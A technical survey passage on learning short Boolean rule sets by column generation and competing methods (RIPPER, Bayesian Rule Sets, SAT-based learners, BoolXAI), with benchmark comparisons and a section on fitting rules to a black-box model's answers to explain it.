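On the transfusion data, which describe 748 blood donors, Lawless and colleagues certified a gap of at most 0.7% between their rule set and the best possible one with C = 15. Methods that choose from a list of clauses drawn up in advance can't provide such a guarantee for clauses outside the list. But the guarantee covers only the training data, and a nearly optimal rule set can still predict poorly if the features carry little information. In the 2018 experiments, rule sets from column generation correctly classified 77.9% of unseen transfusion cases, compared with 76.2% for rule sets with no clauses.

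### Why pricing is hard

Column generation searches for useful clauses instead of listing them all, but the search can be difficult too. Lawless and colleagues prove that this search, called the pricing problem, is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every instance would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from vertex cover, a problem in that family, where the goal is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line between points.

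One way to turn a network into a pricing problem is to create a feature for each point and a negative case for each line. Each negative case has every feature except the two for the ends of its line. A clause excludes that case only if it requires at least one of those two features, so a clause that excludes every negative case corresponds to a set of points that touches every line. In a network of three points in a row, for example, the middle point touches both lines, so a clause that requires only its feature excludes both negative cases.

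Now set λ to 0.5. Each condition adds 0.5 to the reduced cost and each negative that satisfies the clause adds 1, so another condition is worth its price whenever it excludes another negative. The clause with the lowest reduced cost excludes all the negatives with as few conditions as possible, which is the answer to the vertex cover problem. (Positives that have every feature satisfy any clause, so they lower all the reduced costs by the same amount.)

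NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers handle many practical instances without trouble. But it means that no known method guarantees a quick answer as the data grow.

### What larger datasets cost

Dash and colleagues consider the full procedure practical for small datasets, meaning roughly up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred binary features. They measure the size of a pricing problem by adding up the number of variables in each constraint. With 5,000 positives, 5,000 negatives, and 100 features plus their negations, every case lacks exactly 100 of the 200 features. Each positive then needs 100 constraints with two variables each, and each negative needs one constraint with 101 variables, for a total of about 1.5 million. They could not always solve the pricing problem in a reasonable time once this total reached 100,000. Above a million, their solver rarely found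 any useful clause before time ran out.

They therefore limited each pricing problem to 45 seconds and the whole run to 300 seconds in their main comparison. The pricing limit matters little as long as the solver keeps finding clauses with negative reduced costs, since any such clause can improve the restricted program. The algorithm adds all the ones the solver returns, even if the best clause is not among them. But if the solver finds none in 45 seconds and hasn't proved that none exist, the algorithm no longer has a lower bound and so can't provide a certificate.

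The algorithm then switches to a faster search over clauses with up to five conditions. It starts with single conditions, scores each by its reduced cost, and extends the most promising ones one condition at a time. Lawless and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best clauses at each length. Their beam widths are 50, 20, 6, 6 and 5.

A beam search can miss a clause whose conditions score poorly on their own. Suppose all ten positives have both X and Y, while 40 negatives have only X and another 40 have only Y. Lower scores are better. In the first round, X and Y each score 40 − 10 = 30, but X AND Y scores −10, the best possible. If enough other conditions score below 30 to fill the beam, the search drops X and Y before trying them together. Solving the pricing problem exactly would find the pair.

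For the largest datasets, Dash and colleagues also simplify the pricing problem by sampling. They draw about 2,000 cases at random, on average, and if the problem is still too big, they also draw a random subset of the features. In the example with 10,000 cases, sampling 2,000 reduces the size from 1.5 million to about 300,000, and keeping about a third of the features then reduces it to the target of 100,000. A clause that looks useful only on the sample does little harm, because the restricted program covers all the cases and can give the clause a weight of zero. The search can miss a useful clause if the sample leaves out one of its features, but a later round draws a new sample.

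Choosing C by cross-validation multiplies the number of runs, so Dash and colleagues cut the time limits for these runs to 30 seconds for pricing and 120 seconds overall. To compensate, they pooled the clauses generated under all the values of C and solved the final integer program again with all of them, but they acknowledge that the shorter limits and heavier sampling made the solutions worse on large datasets.

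### The version in AI Explainability 360

Most people who want to try the method will come across a different algorithm, the "light" version in AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source toolkit of methods for explaining models. Arya and colleagues, who built the toolkit, wanted users not to need CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver whose cost can be prohibitive. Their version keeps the linear program and the dual values but replaces both integer programs with beam searches, one to find new clauses and one to choose the final rule set.

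The light version also has no limit C. It divides the Hamming loss by the number of training cases and adds a penalty for each clause and each condition. In the toolkit's documentation, AIX360's *Directly Interpretable Supervised Explainers*, both penalties default to 0.001. On 10,000 cases, a clause with two conditions adds 0.003 to the objective, which equals 30 units of Hamming loss, so it is worth including only if it lowers the Hamming loss by more than 30. If the outcome of interest occurs in only 15 of the 10,000 cases, no clause can lower the loss enough to offset its penalty, and the best rule set under the default settings is empty.

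By default, the beam search keeps five clauses at each length and builds clauses of up to ten conditions. Twenty-three numerical features can yield 414 binary ones, for which the search scores at most about 19,000 clauses per round. The documentation also lists defaults of 100 rounds and 100 seconds for column generation.

According to Arya and colleagues, the search for new clauses needs only a clause with a negative reduced cost, not the best one, so using a heuristic does less damage than one might expect. However, useful clauses may still exist when the beam search finds none, and the light version gives no guarantee of how close its rule set is to the best. On average across the 15 datasets they tested, it balanced accuracy and length less well than the integer-programming version but better than the earlier methods in the comparison. A beam width of five did better than one or three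 on most datasets. A study that cites the 2018 paper but runs this toolkit therefore uses a weaker search and a penalty instead of a limit, so its results may understate what the published method can do.

In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020) make a similar change to describe the patients for whom doctors might plausibly choose either of two treatments. They also use beam search for pricing. For the final choice among the generated clauses, they solve a covering problem greedily, adding one clause at a time without reconsidering earlier choices. They require the rule set to cover a given share of the positives instead of penalizing each missed positive. The causal-inference library DoWhy includes a simplified version of their code (PyWhy, *dowhy.causal_refuters.overrule.BCS package*).

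The toolkit has changed little in recent years. According to Safety CLI, a service that tracks security flaws in software packages, the latest release, version 0.3.0, came out on July 31, 2023. It was still the latest version on the Python Package Index in May 2026. The release added other rule-learning algorithms and let users install the rule module separately, but the documentation still describes the column-generation method as a heuristic beam search. IBM's *rulelearn*, a smaller package with fewer dependencies, contains the same light edition of the method.

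col_gen_estimator is another open-source option for users who want the original length limit. It takes C as a setting, solves the pricing problem with the free integer-programming solver CBC, and can continue column generation until no improving clause remains. It also lets the user penalize a missed positive more than a wrongly accepted negative.

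## Other ways to learn a short rule set, and how they compare

Column generation chooses all the clauses of a rule set together, and on small datasets it can check its choice against every clause the features allow. Most other learners save time by either picking clauses one at a time or picking from a short list. An invented example shows the drawback of each shortcut. There are 14 positive cases and many negatives. The learner can use five clauses of one condition each, and no negative satisfies any of them.

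| Clause | Positives it covers | How many |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| Q | 8 to 14 | 7 |
| R | 1 to 4 and 8 to 11 | 8 |
| S | 5, 6, 12 and 13 | 4 |
| T | 7 and 14 | 2 |

P and Q together cover every positive with a complexity of 4. Column generation with C = 4 would find them, because every other solution within that limit, even a fractional one, leaves some positive partly uncovered.

### One clause at a time

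A covering learner finds one good clause, removes the cases it covers and repeats this on the remaining cases. In the example, it starts with R, which covers eight positives. Of the six that remain, S covers four, while P and Q cover only three each, so the learner takes S, and then T for the last two. The result has three clauses instead of two. Deleting a clause afterwards doesn't help, since each covers positives that the other two miss.

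The best-known learner of this kind is RIPPER, which Cohen (1995) built by modifying an earlier, less accurate program in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*. According to the lecture slides *RIPPER*, it writes clauses for the rarer class first. It grows each clause on two thirds of the cases, then immediately simplifies it using the other third, to remove conditions that fit only chance patterns in the first group. According to the documentation of Weka, a machine-learning toolkit with its own version of RIPPER, the program later deletes any clause that increases the total description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the rules and list the cases they get wrong.

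RIPPER's advantage is speed. Cohen found that its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of cases, and that it could handle hundreds of thousands of noisy ones. On 22 of 37 test problems it made no more errors than C4.5rules, a program that extracts rules from decision trees. But RIPPER doesn't search for the best rule set as a whole. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*, describe it as greedy, with local adjustments at the end. In the example, replacing any one of R, S and T by P or Q leaves at least one positive uncovered, so a learner that accepts only improvements would keep all three. RIPPER also has no equivalent of C, so the user has to accept whatever length of rule set it produces.

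### Mining candidates and choosing among them

Other learners first use standard data-mining algorithms to collect clauses that many cases satisfy, and then search for a good combination. They can compare the set of P and Q with the set of R, S and T. Their weakness is that a clause the mining step leaves out can never appear in the result.

Interpretable Decision Sets, the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, mines clauses that hold for at least 1% of the cases in their experiments. It then scores each possible rule set by a weighted sum of seven terms. These reward fewer rules, fewer conditions, less overlap between rules for the same class, less overlap between rules for different classes, at least one rule for every class, rules that cover few wrong cases, and sets that correctly cover many cases. On records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases, the method produced 12 rules with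 an average of 3.2 conditions, while CN2, an older greedy learner, produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8. The shorter set predicted somewhat less well, with an AUC of 61.2 compared with 64.8 for CN2. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and guessing scores 50.

The search adds and removes rules at random in a way that guarantees, on average, a score of at least about two fifths of the best possible. This guarantee covers only the mined candidates, and it is weak because the formula subtracts faults from large constants to keep every term positive. With 1,000 cases, 100 candidates of up to three conditions, two classes and equal weights, an empty rule set scores 20,100,400, and no rule set can score more than 20,101,402. The empty set therefore gets over 99.99% of the best possible score, so the guarantee doesn't exclude it.

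Bayesian Rule Sets, the method of Wang and colleagues, gives every rule set a prior probability, higher for sets with few, short clauses, and looks for the set with the highest product of this probability and fit to the data. It searches by simulated annealing, which makes small random changes and sometimes accepts one that makes the set worse, though less often as the search goes on. Each step picks a misclassified case, then adds or swaps in a clause to cover it if it is a positive, or removes or replaces a clause if it is a negative. Because annealing can accept a worse set, it can get from R and S to P and Q through R and P, which cover one positive fewer than R and S. But if it adds T to R and S instead, no case is misclassified, so the next step has no case to start from and the search never reaches the shorter set.

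Wang and colleagues also prove that every clause in the best rule set must cover a minimum number of cases. This minimum rises as the search finds better sets, so the algorithm can discard more candidates without losing the best set. Their other filter lacks this guarantee because it judges each clause on its own, and so can discard one that is useful only in combination with others. On one advertising dataset, they mined a million clauses of up to three conditions that each held for at least 5% of the positive cases, then kept the 5,000 most informative.

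Wang and colleagues ran two simulations to separate the effect of the search from that of the candidate list, using labels generated from 20 hidden clauses. When those clauses were among the candidates, annealing usually recovered them, or a set that produced the same labels, in few steps. When the method had to mine its own candidates, it chose about 12 clauses on average and lost some accuracy, more so when there were many features. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the restriction to short rules rather than to the annealing.

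### A fixed number of clauses, improved in turn

Su and colleagues fix the number of clauses in advance and let the algorithm rewrite the conditions inside them, without any rule mining. Their loss differs slightly from that of Dash and colleagues. In its DNF form, the penalty for a missed positive is the number of conditions it fails in the clause it comes closest to satisfying, so a near miss adds less to the loss than a complete one.

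Su and colleagues propose two ways to reduce this loss. Block coordinate descent retrains one clause while holding the others fixed, and ignores the positives that the others already cover. Alternating minimisation assigns each positive to the clause it comes closest to satisfying, retrains every clause on its own positives and all the negatives, then reassigns the positives. Each retraining solves a linear program, so the solution may include fractions of conditions. Simple rounding could put both "debt > $1,000" and "debt > $2,000" into one clause, where the first is redundant. Their rounding method avoids such pairs. On a dataset of sonar signals, this reduced the lowest error rate of a simple covering learner from 25.5% to 22.1%.

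Both methods can stop at a rule set that no single step improves. Su and colleagues start them from the output of a covering learner, which would be R and S in the example with two clauses. Each of these clauses is the best partner for the other, so both methods stop there with two positives uncovered, although P and Q would cover all 14. Neither method provides a lower bound that would reveal the problem.

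The error rate also depends on the number of clauses. On the Pima diabetes data, alternating minimisation had an error rate of 22.7% with two clauses and 24.9% with five, which Su and colleagues interpret as overfitting. These rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 18 settings, as judged on the test cases. Dash and colleagues later chose the setting from the training data alone, allowed up to ten clauses, and got an error rate of 26.8% on the Pima data.

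### Exact search with SAT and MaxSAT solvers

Exact methods choose all the clauses jointly from the full range of possible clauses, but they take longer to run. A SAT solver takes a list of logical constraints on yes/no variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. A MaxSAT solver also accepts soft constraints, each with a weight, and minimises the total weight of those its solution breaks.

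Malioutov and Meel (2018), in *MLIC*, turn rule learning into a MaxSAT problem. One variable for each pair of a clause and a feature records whether the clause requires the feature, and one variable for each case records whether the rule set may get that case wrong. In the DNF version, the hard constraints concern the cases without this permission:

- For a positive, at least one clause must require none of the features the case lacks.
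- For a negative, every clause must require at least one feature the case lacks.

The soft constraints add a fixed penalty for each permitted error and a smaller one for each condition. Ten clauses over 414 features need 4,140 variables for the conditions, whereas a list of all possible clauses would have 2^414 − 1 entries. The method counts each misclassified case once, so it minimises the number of errors instead of the Hamming loss.

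Small encodings can still be very hard to solve. Ghosh and Meel (2020) state that MLIC was too slow to use in practice. Their version, IMLI, splits the data into parts and solves them in sequence, carrying the rules from each part to the next. This makes larger datasets manageable, but finding the best answer for each part may not give the best answer for the whole dataset. *An Incremental MaxSAT-based Model to Learn Interpretable and Balanced Classification Rules* (2024) points out that IMLI may also combine very long rules with very short ones, because it penalises the total size of the rule set.

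Exact methods differ in how they define the smallest rule set. Earlier ones minimised the number of rules first and the number of conditions second, so they would choose two rules of ten conditions each over three rules of two conditions each. In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) instead minimise the total number of conditions, which favours the three rules because they have 6 conditions in total rather than 20. They report rule sets almost as accurate as those of the best heuristics and far more concise.

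Yu and colleagues also distinguish between rule sets that make as few training errors as possible and sparse ones that allow more errors in order to be shorter. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares exact decision sets with exact decision lists and finds sets preferable for models that make no training errors, but lists preferable for sparse models. A reader who wants a short, imperfect summary may therefore do better with an ordered list, although ELSE takes extra effort to follow. In either form, a model that makes no training errors has to reproduce any wrong labels in the training data.

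### Formulas with "at least k of"

Some simple rules are long when written in DNF. "At least three of these five symptoms" takes ten clauses of three conditions each, for a complexity of 40. In *BoolXAI*, Kadıoğlu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add the operators AtLeast, AtMost and Choose (exactly k of a list) to AND and OR. With AtLeast, the same rule has a complexity of 6, counted as features plus operators. A decision tree they trained on this rule had 19 splits.

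BoolXAI starts from a random formula and changes it by small steps, such as swapping a feature, removing a branch or replacing one operator with another. It also uses simulated annealing, with several restarts. On 500,000 cases with 100 features it takes about a minute on a laptop, partly because its default settings use only 2,000 sampled cases. On nine public datasets, formulas with one operator and three features reached an average balanced accuracy of 80%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.)

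The shorter count does not always mean an easier formula. For predicting which visitors to an online shop will buy, BoolXAI found

AtMost1(PageValues ≤ 5.55, PageValues ≤ 0, BounceRates > 0.025),

with a complexity of 4. The first two conditions overlap, and working through the combinations gives an equivalent DNF: PageValues > 5.55, OR PageValues > 0 AND BounceRates ≤ 0.025. That has a complexity of 5 and takes much less effort to apply.

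Like the other local searches, BoolXAI gives no bound on how far its answer is from the best. Its users were also confused to get quite different rules with similar scores. Kadıoğlu and colleagues recommend finding the features that recur in the ten best formulas and rerunning the search with only those features. This makes the output more stable, but the discarded formulas may have described the data just as well. Column generation has a related problem. Lawless and colleagues report that small changes in the training data can alter its rule sets.

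### The 2018 benchmark

Dash and colleagues compared column generation with several of these methods on 15 public datasets. They used ten-fold cross-validation, holding back a different tenth of the data for testing each time. All the rule learners received the same splits and binary features. With different features, a learner could do better because of finer thresholds rather than a better search.

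The first experiment varied each method's length setting and plotted test accuracy against complexity. Column generation had the best curve throughout on 7 of the 15 datasets. Bayesian Rule Sets, alternating minimisation and block coordinate descent each led, alone or jointly, on one or two. RIPPER was not part of this experiment. The curves for Bayesian Rule Sets were short because changing its setting from 0.001 to 1,000 barely changed the length of its rule sets.

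In the second experiment, they chose the length settings of column generation and the two methods of Su and colleagues by cross-validation within the training data, and added RIPPER and a random forest. These are some of the averages, with complexity in brackets:

| Dataset | Column generation | RIPPER | Bayesian Rule Sets | Alternating minimisation | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 85.3% (93.0) | 84.5% (177.3) | 82.5% (97.2) | 80.7% (11.5) | 86.6% |
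| Bank marketing | 90.0% (9.9) | 89.9% (56.4) | 87.4% (13.2) | 90.0% (6.8) | 88.7% |
| Adult | 83.5% (88.0) | 83.6% (133.3) | 81.7% (39.1) | 83.0% (15.0) | 84.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% (32.0) | 98.2% (32.9) | 99.9% (32.0) | 84.3% (24.9) | 98.8% |
| Gas sensors | 98.0% (123.9) | 99.0% (145.3) | 92.2% (22.4) | 97.6% (62.4) | 99.7% |
| Musk | 95.6% (123.9) | 95.9% (143.4) | 93.3% (33.9) | 96.9% (101.3) | 86.2% |
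| Liver patients (ILPD) | 69.6% (10.9) | 69.8% (9.5) | 69.8% (4.4) | 71.5% (0.0) | 69.8% |

Column generation's main advantage over RIPPER was shorter rule sets. Each method was more accurate on seven of the 15 datasets, and they tied on the other. Column generation was never more than one percentage point less accurate. On the magic data it was slightly more accurate with about half the complexity, and on bank marketing it matched RIPPER's accuracy with less than a fifth of the complexity. On tic-tac-toe it found the exact eight-clause rule. Bayesian Rule Sets nearly found it too, helped by allowing up to three conditions per clause, the number of squares in a winning line.

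Column generation did less well on the musk and gas data, which have the most features. In the first experiment it did not have the best curve on either dataset, although it reached the highest accuracy on gas once it could use long rule sets. In the second, alternating minimisation found more accurate and apparently shorter rule sets on musk. The difference in length is uncertain because Dash and colleagues print the same complexity and standard error for column generation on both datasets, which may be a copying mistake. The methods of Su and colleagues were also more accurate on some datasets when rule sets had to be very short. On bank marketing, block coordinate descent reached 89.7% accuracy with a complexity of 2.1, which is little more than a single condition.

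Interpretable Decision Sets was not tested fairly. Dash and colleagues could not run the available code in a practical time with more than 1,000 candidates, and they suspect it handled threshold-based features poorly. On the banknote data, the method scored 65.2%, while every other rule learner scored above 98%. Filip and Kliegr later wrote *PyIDS*, an implementation that runs up to several orders of magnitude faster, so the low scores may be due in large part to the original code and the restrictions it imposed.

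### Comparing with a constant answer

On the liver data, alternating minimisation and block coordinate descent returned empty rule sets, which make the same prediction for every case. These had the highest score, 71.5%, and every method that learned something did worse, including the random forest. Column generation (69.6%) and RIPPER (69.8%) therefore did worse than a constant prediction, though their scores alone could be mistaken for evidence of a moderately useful pattern.

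Any table of rule learners should therefore include the accuracy of always predicting the more common class. This baseline also matters for the bank marketing data, where about 89% of customers turned the bank's offer down, so column generation's 90.0% accuracy is only about one point better than predicting "no" for everyone. Its rule set is still shorter than RIPPER's, but accuracy on this dataset hardly distinguishes a good learner from a poor one. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem, because predicting the same class for everyone always scores 50%.

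### Where column generation stands now

The journal version by Lawless and colleagues added the FICO credit data, on which a two-clause rule set from column generation had won a contest for interpretable models. Column generation also had the best curve on this dataset, which brought its total to 8 of 16 datasets. With the length chosen by cross-validation, it reached 71.7% accuracy at a complexity of 13.3. RIPPER reached 71.8% at a complexity of 88.1, and alternating minimisation reached 71.2% at 8.7. The random forest reached 73.1%.

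Newer learners go beyond plain DNF, which makes direct comparison harder. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) describes a heuristic that learns rules that give probabilities and handle more than two classes. The heuristic chooses rules by description length, which also guides RIPPER's final deletions. Its rule sets are less complex than those of a wide range of rule-based methods, and their predictions are highly competitive. Kadıoğlu and colleagues compare BoolXAI with decision trees, CNF rules and rules from integer programming, but do not list column generation among the competitors. They argue that exact methods become a bottleneck on large datasets and that requiring a special solver makes software harder to install and maintain.

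The first of these objections partly applies to column generation, which also falls back on sampling and beam search when the data are large. On large datasets it is one good heuristic among several, and the 2018 results, which used that year's solvers and time limits, don't establish that it beats later learners. On datasets of up to a couple of thousand cases, unlike RIPPER, the mining methods and the local searches, it still offers both a strict limit on length and a bound on how much better any other rule set within that limit could fit the training data.

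## Fitting the rules to a black box's answers instead of the true labels

A rule learner works with whatever labels it gets, so describing a black box takes different data but not a different algorithm. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of cases and put some of them aside for testing.
2. Run the black box on all the cases and record its answers.
3. Use these answers as the labels.
4. Learn a rule set from the remaining cases.
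5. Measure the rule set's fidelity on the test cases.

The procedure never uses the true labels, so the cases can include new applicants whose outcomes nobody knows yet. It also takes little programming. *ReasonX* (2026) uses a few lines of Python to train a neural network, store its predictions and fit a small decision tree to them.

If the black box returns a score, the user must also choose a cut-off above which the score counts as "yes". In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) set the cut-off so that the model's share of "yes" answers matched the share of positives in the training data. A stricter cut-off would change some "yes" labels to "no", and might also change the clauses in the rule set.

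The integer program of Dash and colleagues stays the same, but its terms take on new meanings. In the credit example they change as follows:

| Term | With true labels | With the black box's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | a borrower who proved a high risk | an applicant whom the black box marks as high risk |
| ξᵢ = 1 | the rule set misses a risky borrower | the rule set misses a "yes" of the black box |
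| nₖ | safe borrowers who satisfy clause k | applicants who satisfy clause k but get a "no" from the black box |
| Hamming loss | at least the number of errors | at least the number of disagreements |

A Hamming loss of 40 on 1,000 training cases therefore guarantees a fidelity of at least 96% on those cases.

A black box's answers are in one respect easier to fit than the true labels. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes, and no rule set can predict both correctly. Most black boxes, however, always give the same answer to the same input, so disagreements between the rules and the black box usually come from the length limit, an imperfect search, or binary features that miss part of the black box's input.

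A rule set for "yes" has no clauses that describe a "no", so *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) applies the method of Dash and colleagues twice to a black box's predictions, once for each answer. As a result, a case can satisfy clauses from both rule sets or from neither.

Replacing the true labels with the black box's answers changes only the labels that the black box gets wrong, which are few if it is accurate. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this swap on small language models trained to classify texts, for example as spam or toxic. The surrogates in this comparison were weighted sums of 16 yes/no variables, not DNFs. Average fidelity was 88.8% with weights fitted to the models' answers and 88.7% with weights fitted to the true labels. On 281 test texts that the models got wrong, surrogates fitted to the models' answers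 gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% for those fitted to the true labels. The comparison may understate the effect, because both versions used variables chosen with the help of the models' answers. Still, the swap alone can't be relied on to reveal a black box's mistakes.

### Which cases to ask about

The most convenient cases to learn rules from are often those that the developers used to train the black box. Verma and Gupta (2021) use these cases in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*. However, the black box may have memorised them. If it is right on 99% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones, its answers on the training cases nearly match the true labels and include few of the mistakes it typically makes on new cases.

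Fresh data avoid this problem but may be scarce. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, use about 80% of most datasets to train the black box, 10% to learn the rules and the rest to test them. For one dataset of radar signals, this leaves 71 cases for learning the rules.

Synthetic cases can be generated in any number, and they can separate features that occur together in real data. Verma and Gupta imagine a black box that predicts "will not default" for everyone from California. In their data, all the Californians are over 25 and all the Texans are younger. The rule "over 25" therefore has perfect fidelity on this data. Testing it on more data of the same kind would not reveal that it differs from the black box, but running the black box on a synthetic 30-year-old Texan would.

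Verma and Gupta measured how much such differences matter. Their method, MAGIX, learned up to 20 rules for a black box on each of ten datasets, and they tested the rules on three kinds of cases. The first were real. For the second, which the table calls "shuffled", they drew each feature separately from its real distribution, which breaks the links between features. For the third, they drew each feature evenly from its possible values. They then added synthetic cases of both kinds to the data for learning the rules, without retraining the black box, and repeated the tests. Each cell shows the fidelity before and after this addition:

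| Dataset | Real cases | Shuffled cases | Uniform cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 78.0% → 74.2% | 76.9% → 82.6% | 71.9% → 89.4% |
| Forest | 70.5% → 77.5% | 44.7% → 46.8% | 26.6% → 41.7% |
| Abalone | 90.1% → 79.0% | 57.7% → 36.0% | 10.9% → 13.8% |
| Statlog | 99.6% → 97.4% | 81.7% → 85.4% | 33.0% → 19.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% → 91.9% | 91.5% → 89.4% | 91.8% → 91.4% |

On Statlog, rules that matched the black box almost perfectly on real cases disagreed with it on two thirds of uniformly sampled ones. Training on synthetic cases helped on some datasets and hurt on others. With only 20 rules, covering unrealistic cases probably leaves fewer rules for real ones. For example, rules about 19-year-olds with 30 accounts are of little use to a lender if no such people apply.

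Fidelity can also fall when the mix of real cases changes. Suppose a rule set agrees with a black box on 98% of applicants with at least five accounts and 60% of those with fewer. If one applicant in ten has fewer than five accounts, fidelity is 94.2%. At a new branch where half the applicants do, it is 79%, although neither the rule set nor the black box has changed. The test cases should therefore resemble the people whose treatment the user wants to understand.

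### Precision and coverage of each clause

A single fidelity figure also hides differences between clauses. Verma and Gupta define a rule's coverage as the share of all cases that satisfy it, and its precision as the share of those cases to which the black box gives the answer the rule predicts. Here is an invented rule set with two clauses that don't overlap, tested on 1,000 applicants of whom the black box marks 200 as high risk:

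| Part of the rule set | Applicants | Marked high risk by the black box | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | 150 | 147 | 15% | 98% |
| Clause 2 | 40 | 22 | 4% | 55% |
| Neither clause (predicts "not high risk") | 810 | 31 | 81% | 96% |

The rule set agrees with the black box on 147 + 22 + 779 = 948 applicants, a fidelity of 94.8%. But when clause 2 applies, its prediction of the black box's answer is wrong almost half the time. The integer program may still include the clause, because it covers more missed "yes" answers (22) than "no" answers (18).

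A clause's precision means little unless we know how often the black box gives that answer overall. In an example from Verma and Gupta, the black box puts 1,600 of 2,000 cases in the same class. A clause that covers 1,000 cases at random has a precision of 80% for this class, but we learn nothing from it about how the black box works. Its F1 score is 0.62, which is better than the 0.55 of a clause that covers 600 cases, all of them in the class. MAGIX therefore scores rules by mutual information, which measures how much we learn about the black box's answer from knowing whether a case satisfies the rule, and is zero for the random clause.

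Ramon and colleagues found an extreme case with a model that predicts which Flickr photos will attract many comments. Their rules had a fidelity of 63.2% but an F1 score of 0.8%. The rules almost never predicted "yes", and they agreed with the model mainly because the model predicted "no" for about 63% of the photos.

### A game-playing agent

*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) uses the method of Dash and colleagues to summarise an agent that learned a simple game by trial and error. The agent moves through a 5×5 grid to a goal. It earns 1 point for arriving and up to 0.9 more for a short route. If it steps into lava, it loses 1 point and the game ends. A neural network chooses each action based on an image of the whole grid.

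McCarthy and colleagues trained the agent three times from different random starting points and ran each version in 500 new grids. The agent reached the goal in 97% of these games. At each step they recorded its action and the contents of the 3×2 block of squares in front of it. Each square could be empty or contain lava, a wall or the goal. They used these records as the data for the version of the rule learner in AI Explainability 360.

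The agent has three actions, but a rule set gives only yes/no answers, so McCarthy and colleagues split the choice into two stages. One rule set predicts whether the agent turns or moves forward, and the other predicts whether a turn is to the right or the left. The first had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 score of 62%, and the second had 84% and 83%. ("Accuracy" here means fidelity to the agent.) The two rule sets have six clauses, with a total complexity of 15:

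| Prediction | Clause | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn | wall ahead | 58% |
| Right | wall on the left | 88% |
| Right | goal on the right | 100% |
| Right | lava ahead AND lava ahead to the right | 85% |
| Right | lava ahead AND empty ahead to the right AND empty on the left | 69% |

The rules' 80% accuracy may be no better than that of always predicting "forward". If the F1 score refers to turns, the two figures imply that the rules correctly predicted a turn in about 16% of steps and were wrong in 20%. The agent must then have turned in 16% to 36% of steps, so always predicting "forward" would have been right in 64% to 84%. Many of the missed turns may have been towards a goal outside the six squares, whose position was available only to the network.

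McCarthy and colleagues present "turn if there is a wall ahead" as a clear rule that the agent should always follow. It describes this agent poorly, since the agent walked into the wall in 42% of the steps where one was ahead. They report that in some failed games the agent got stuck until it ran out of steps. Each step spent pushing against a wall adds a nearly identical case to the data, so a few games could account for much of the 42%. The rule's poor fit is useful for finding the fault, which the overall accuracy would have hidden.

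McCarthy and colleagues also suggest imposing the rules on the agent as safety constraints. "Turn if there is lava ahead", a description that holds 99% of the time, would then become a command. They don't report how many steps each clause covers, so the perfect score for "goal on the right" may come from very few steps. They also don't describe any separate test data for the rules.

### Building the rule set from local explanations

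The label swap uses only the black box's answers. Another approach uses a local explainer, such as LIME, KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients, to give each feature a weight for its influence on a single answer. It repeats this for many answers and then combines these local explanations into rules.

CFIRE, the method of Müller and colleagues, produces a separate DNF for each possible answer. It works in four steps:

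1. Run the local explainer on every case that received the answer. Mark a feature as important for a case if it has more than 1% of the total weight.
2. Find the sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these cases. Keep a set only if adding any other feature would lose some of its cases. For example, if income is important whenever accounts and debt both are, the method keeps all three together and drops the pair.
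3. For each set, find the smallest box that contains its cases, meaning one interval per feature. This box is a clause. If it also contains too many cases with other answers, split it with a decision tree.
4. Choose clauses greedily until they cover as many of the cases as possible.

Müller and colleagues run the method with all three local explainers and keep the rules that best match the black box's answers on the data used to learn them. If a new case satisfies clauses for different answers, the prediction comes from the most accurate clause.

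For one neural network trained on the blood-donor data, CFIRE predicted "donated" if the donor's last donation was between 1 and 4 months ago and the total amount donated was between 1,250 and 8,500. This clause does not cover a donor with a total of 9,000, whereas clauses made from single thresholds can extend without limit. CFIRE therefore avoids extrapolating to regions without data, but it leaves unusual cases without a prediction.

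Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, because two networks with similar accuracy can differ in how easy they are to explain. They compared it with Anchors, which looks for a clause that almost guarantees the black box's answer for cases near a given one. Anchors can combine such clauses into a global rule set, either with about as many clauses as CFIRE or with no limit. F1 scores here measure the match with the black box:

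| Dataset | CFIRE: F1 | CFIRE: clauses | Anchors, limited: F1 | Anchors, unlimited: F1 | Anchors, unlimited: clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.93 | 4.4 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 5.6 |
| HELOC (credit histories) | 0.86 | 14.0 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 68.5 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.87 | 9.2 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 21.7 |
| Dry beans | 0.91 | 34.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 64.0 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 4.3 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 10.4 |
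| Vehicles | 0.55 | 19.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 36.6 |

Without the limit, Anchors had a higher F1 score than CFIRE on eight of the 14 datasets and a lower one on five, but it needed 2.2 times as many clauses on average. A method fails on a network if it has no rule for some answer or does no better than chance. CFIRE failed on 13 of the 700 networks, while Anchors failed on 564 with the limit and 65 without it.

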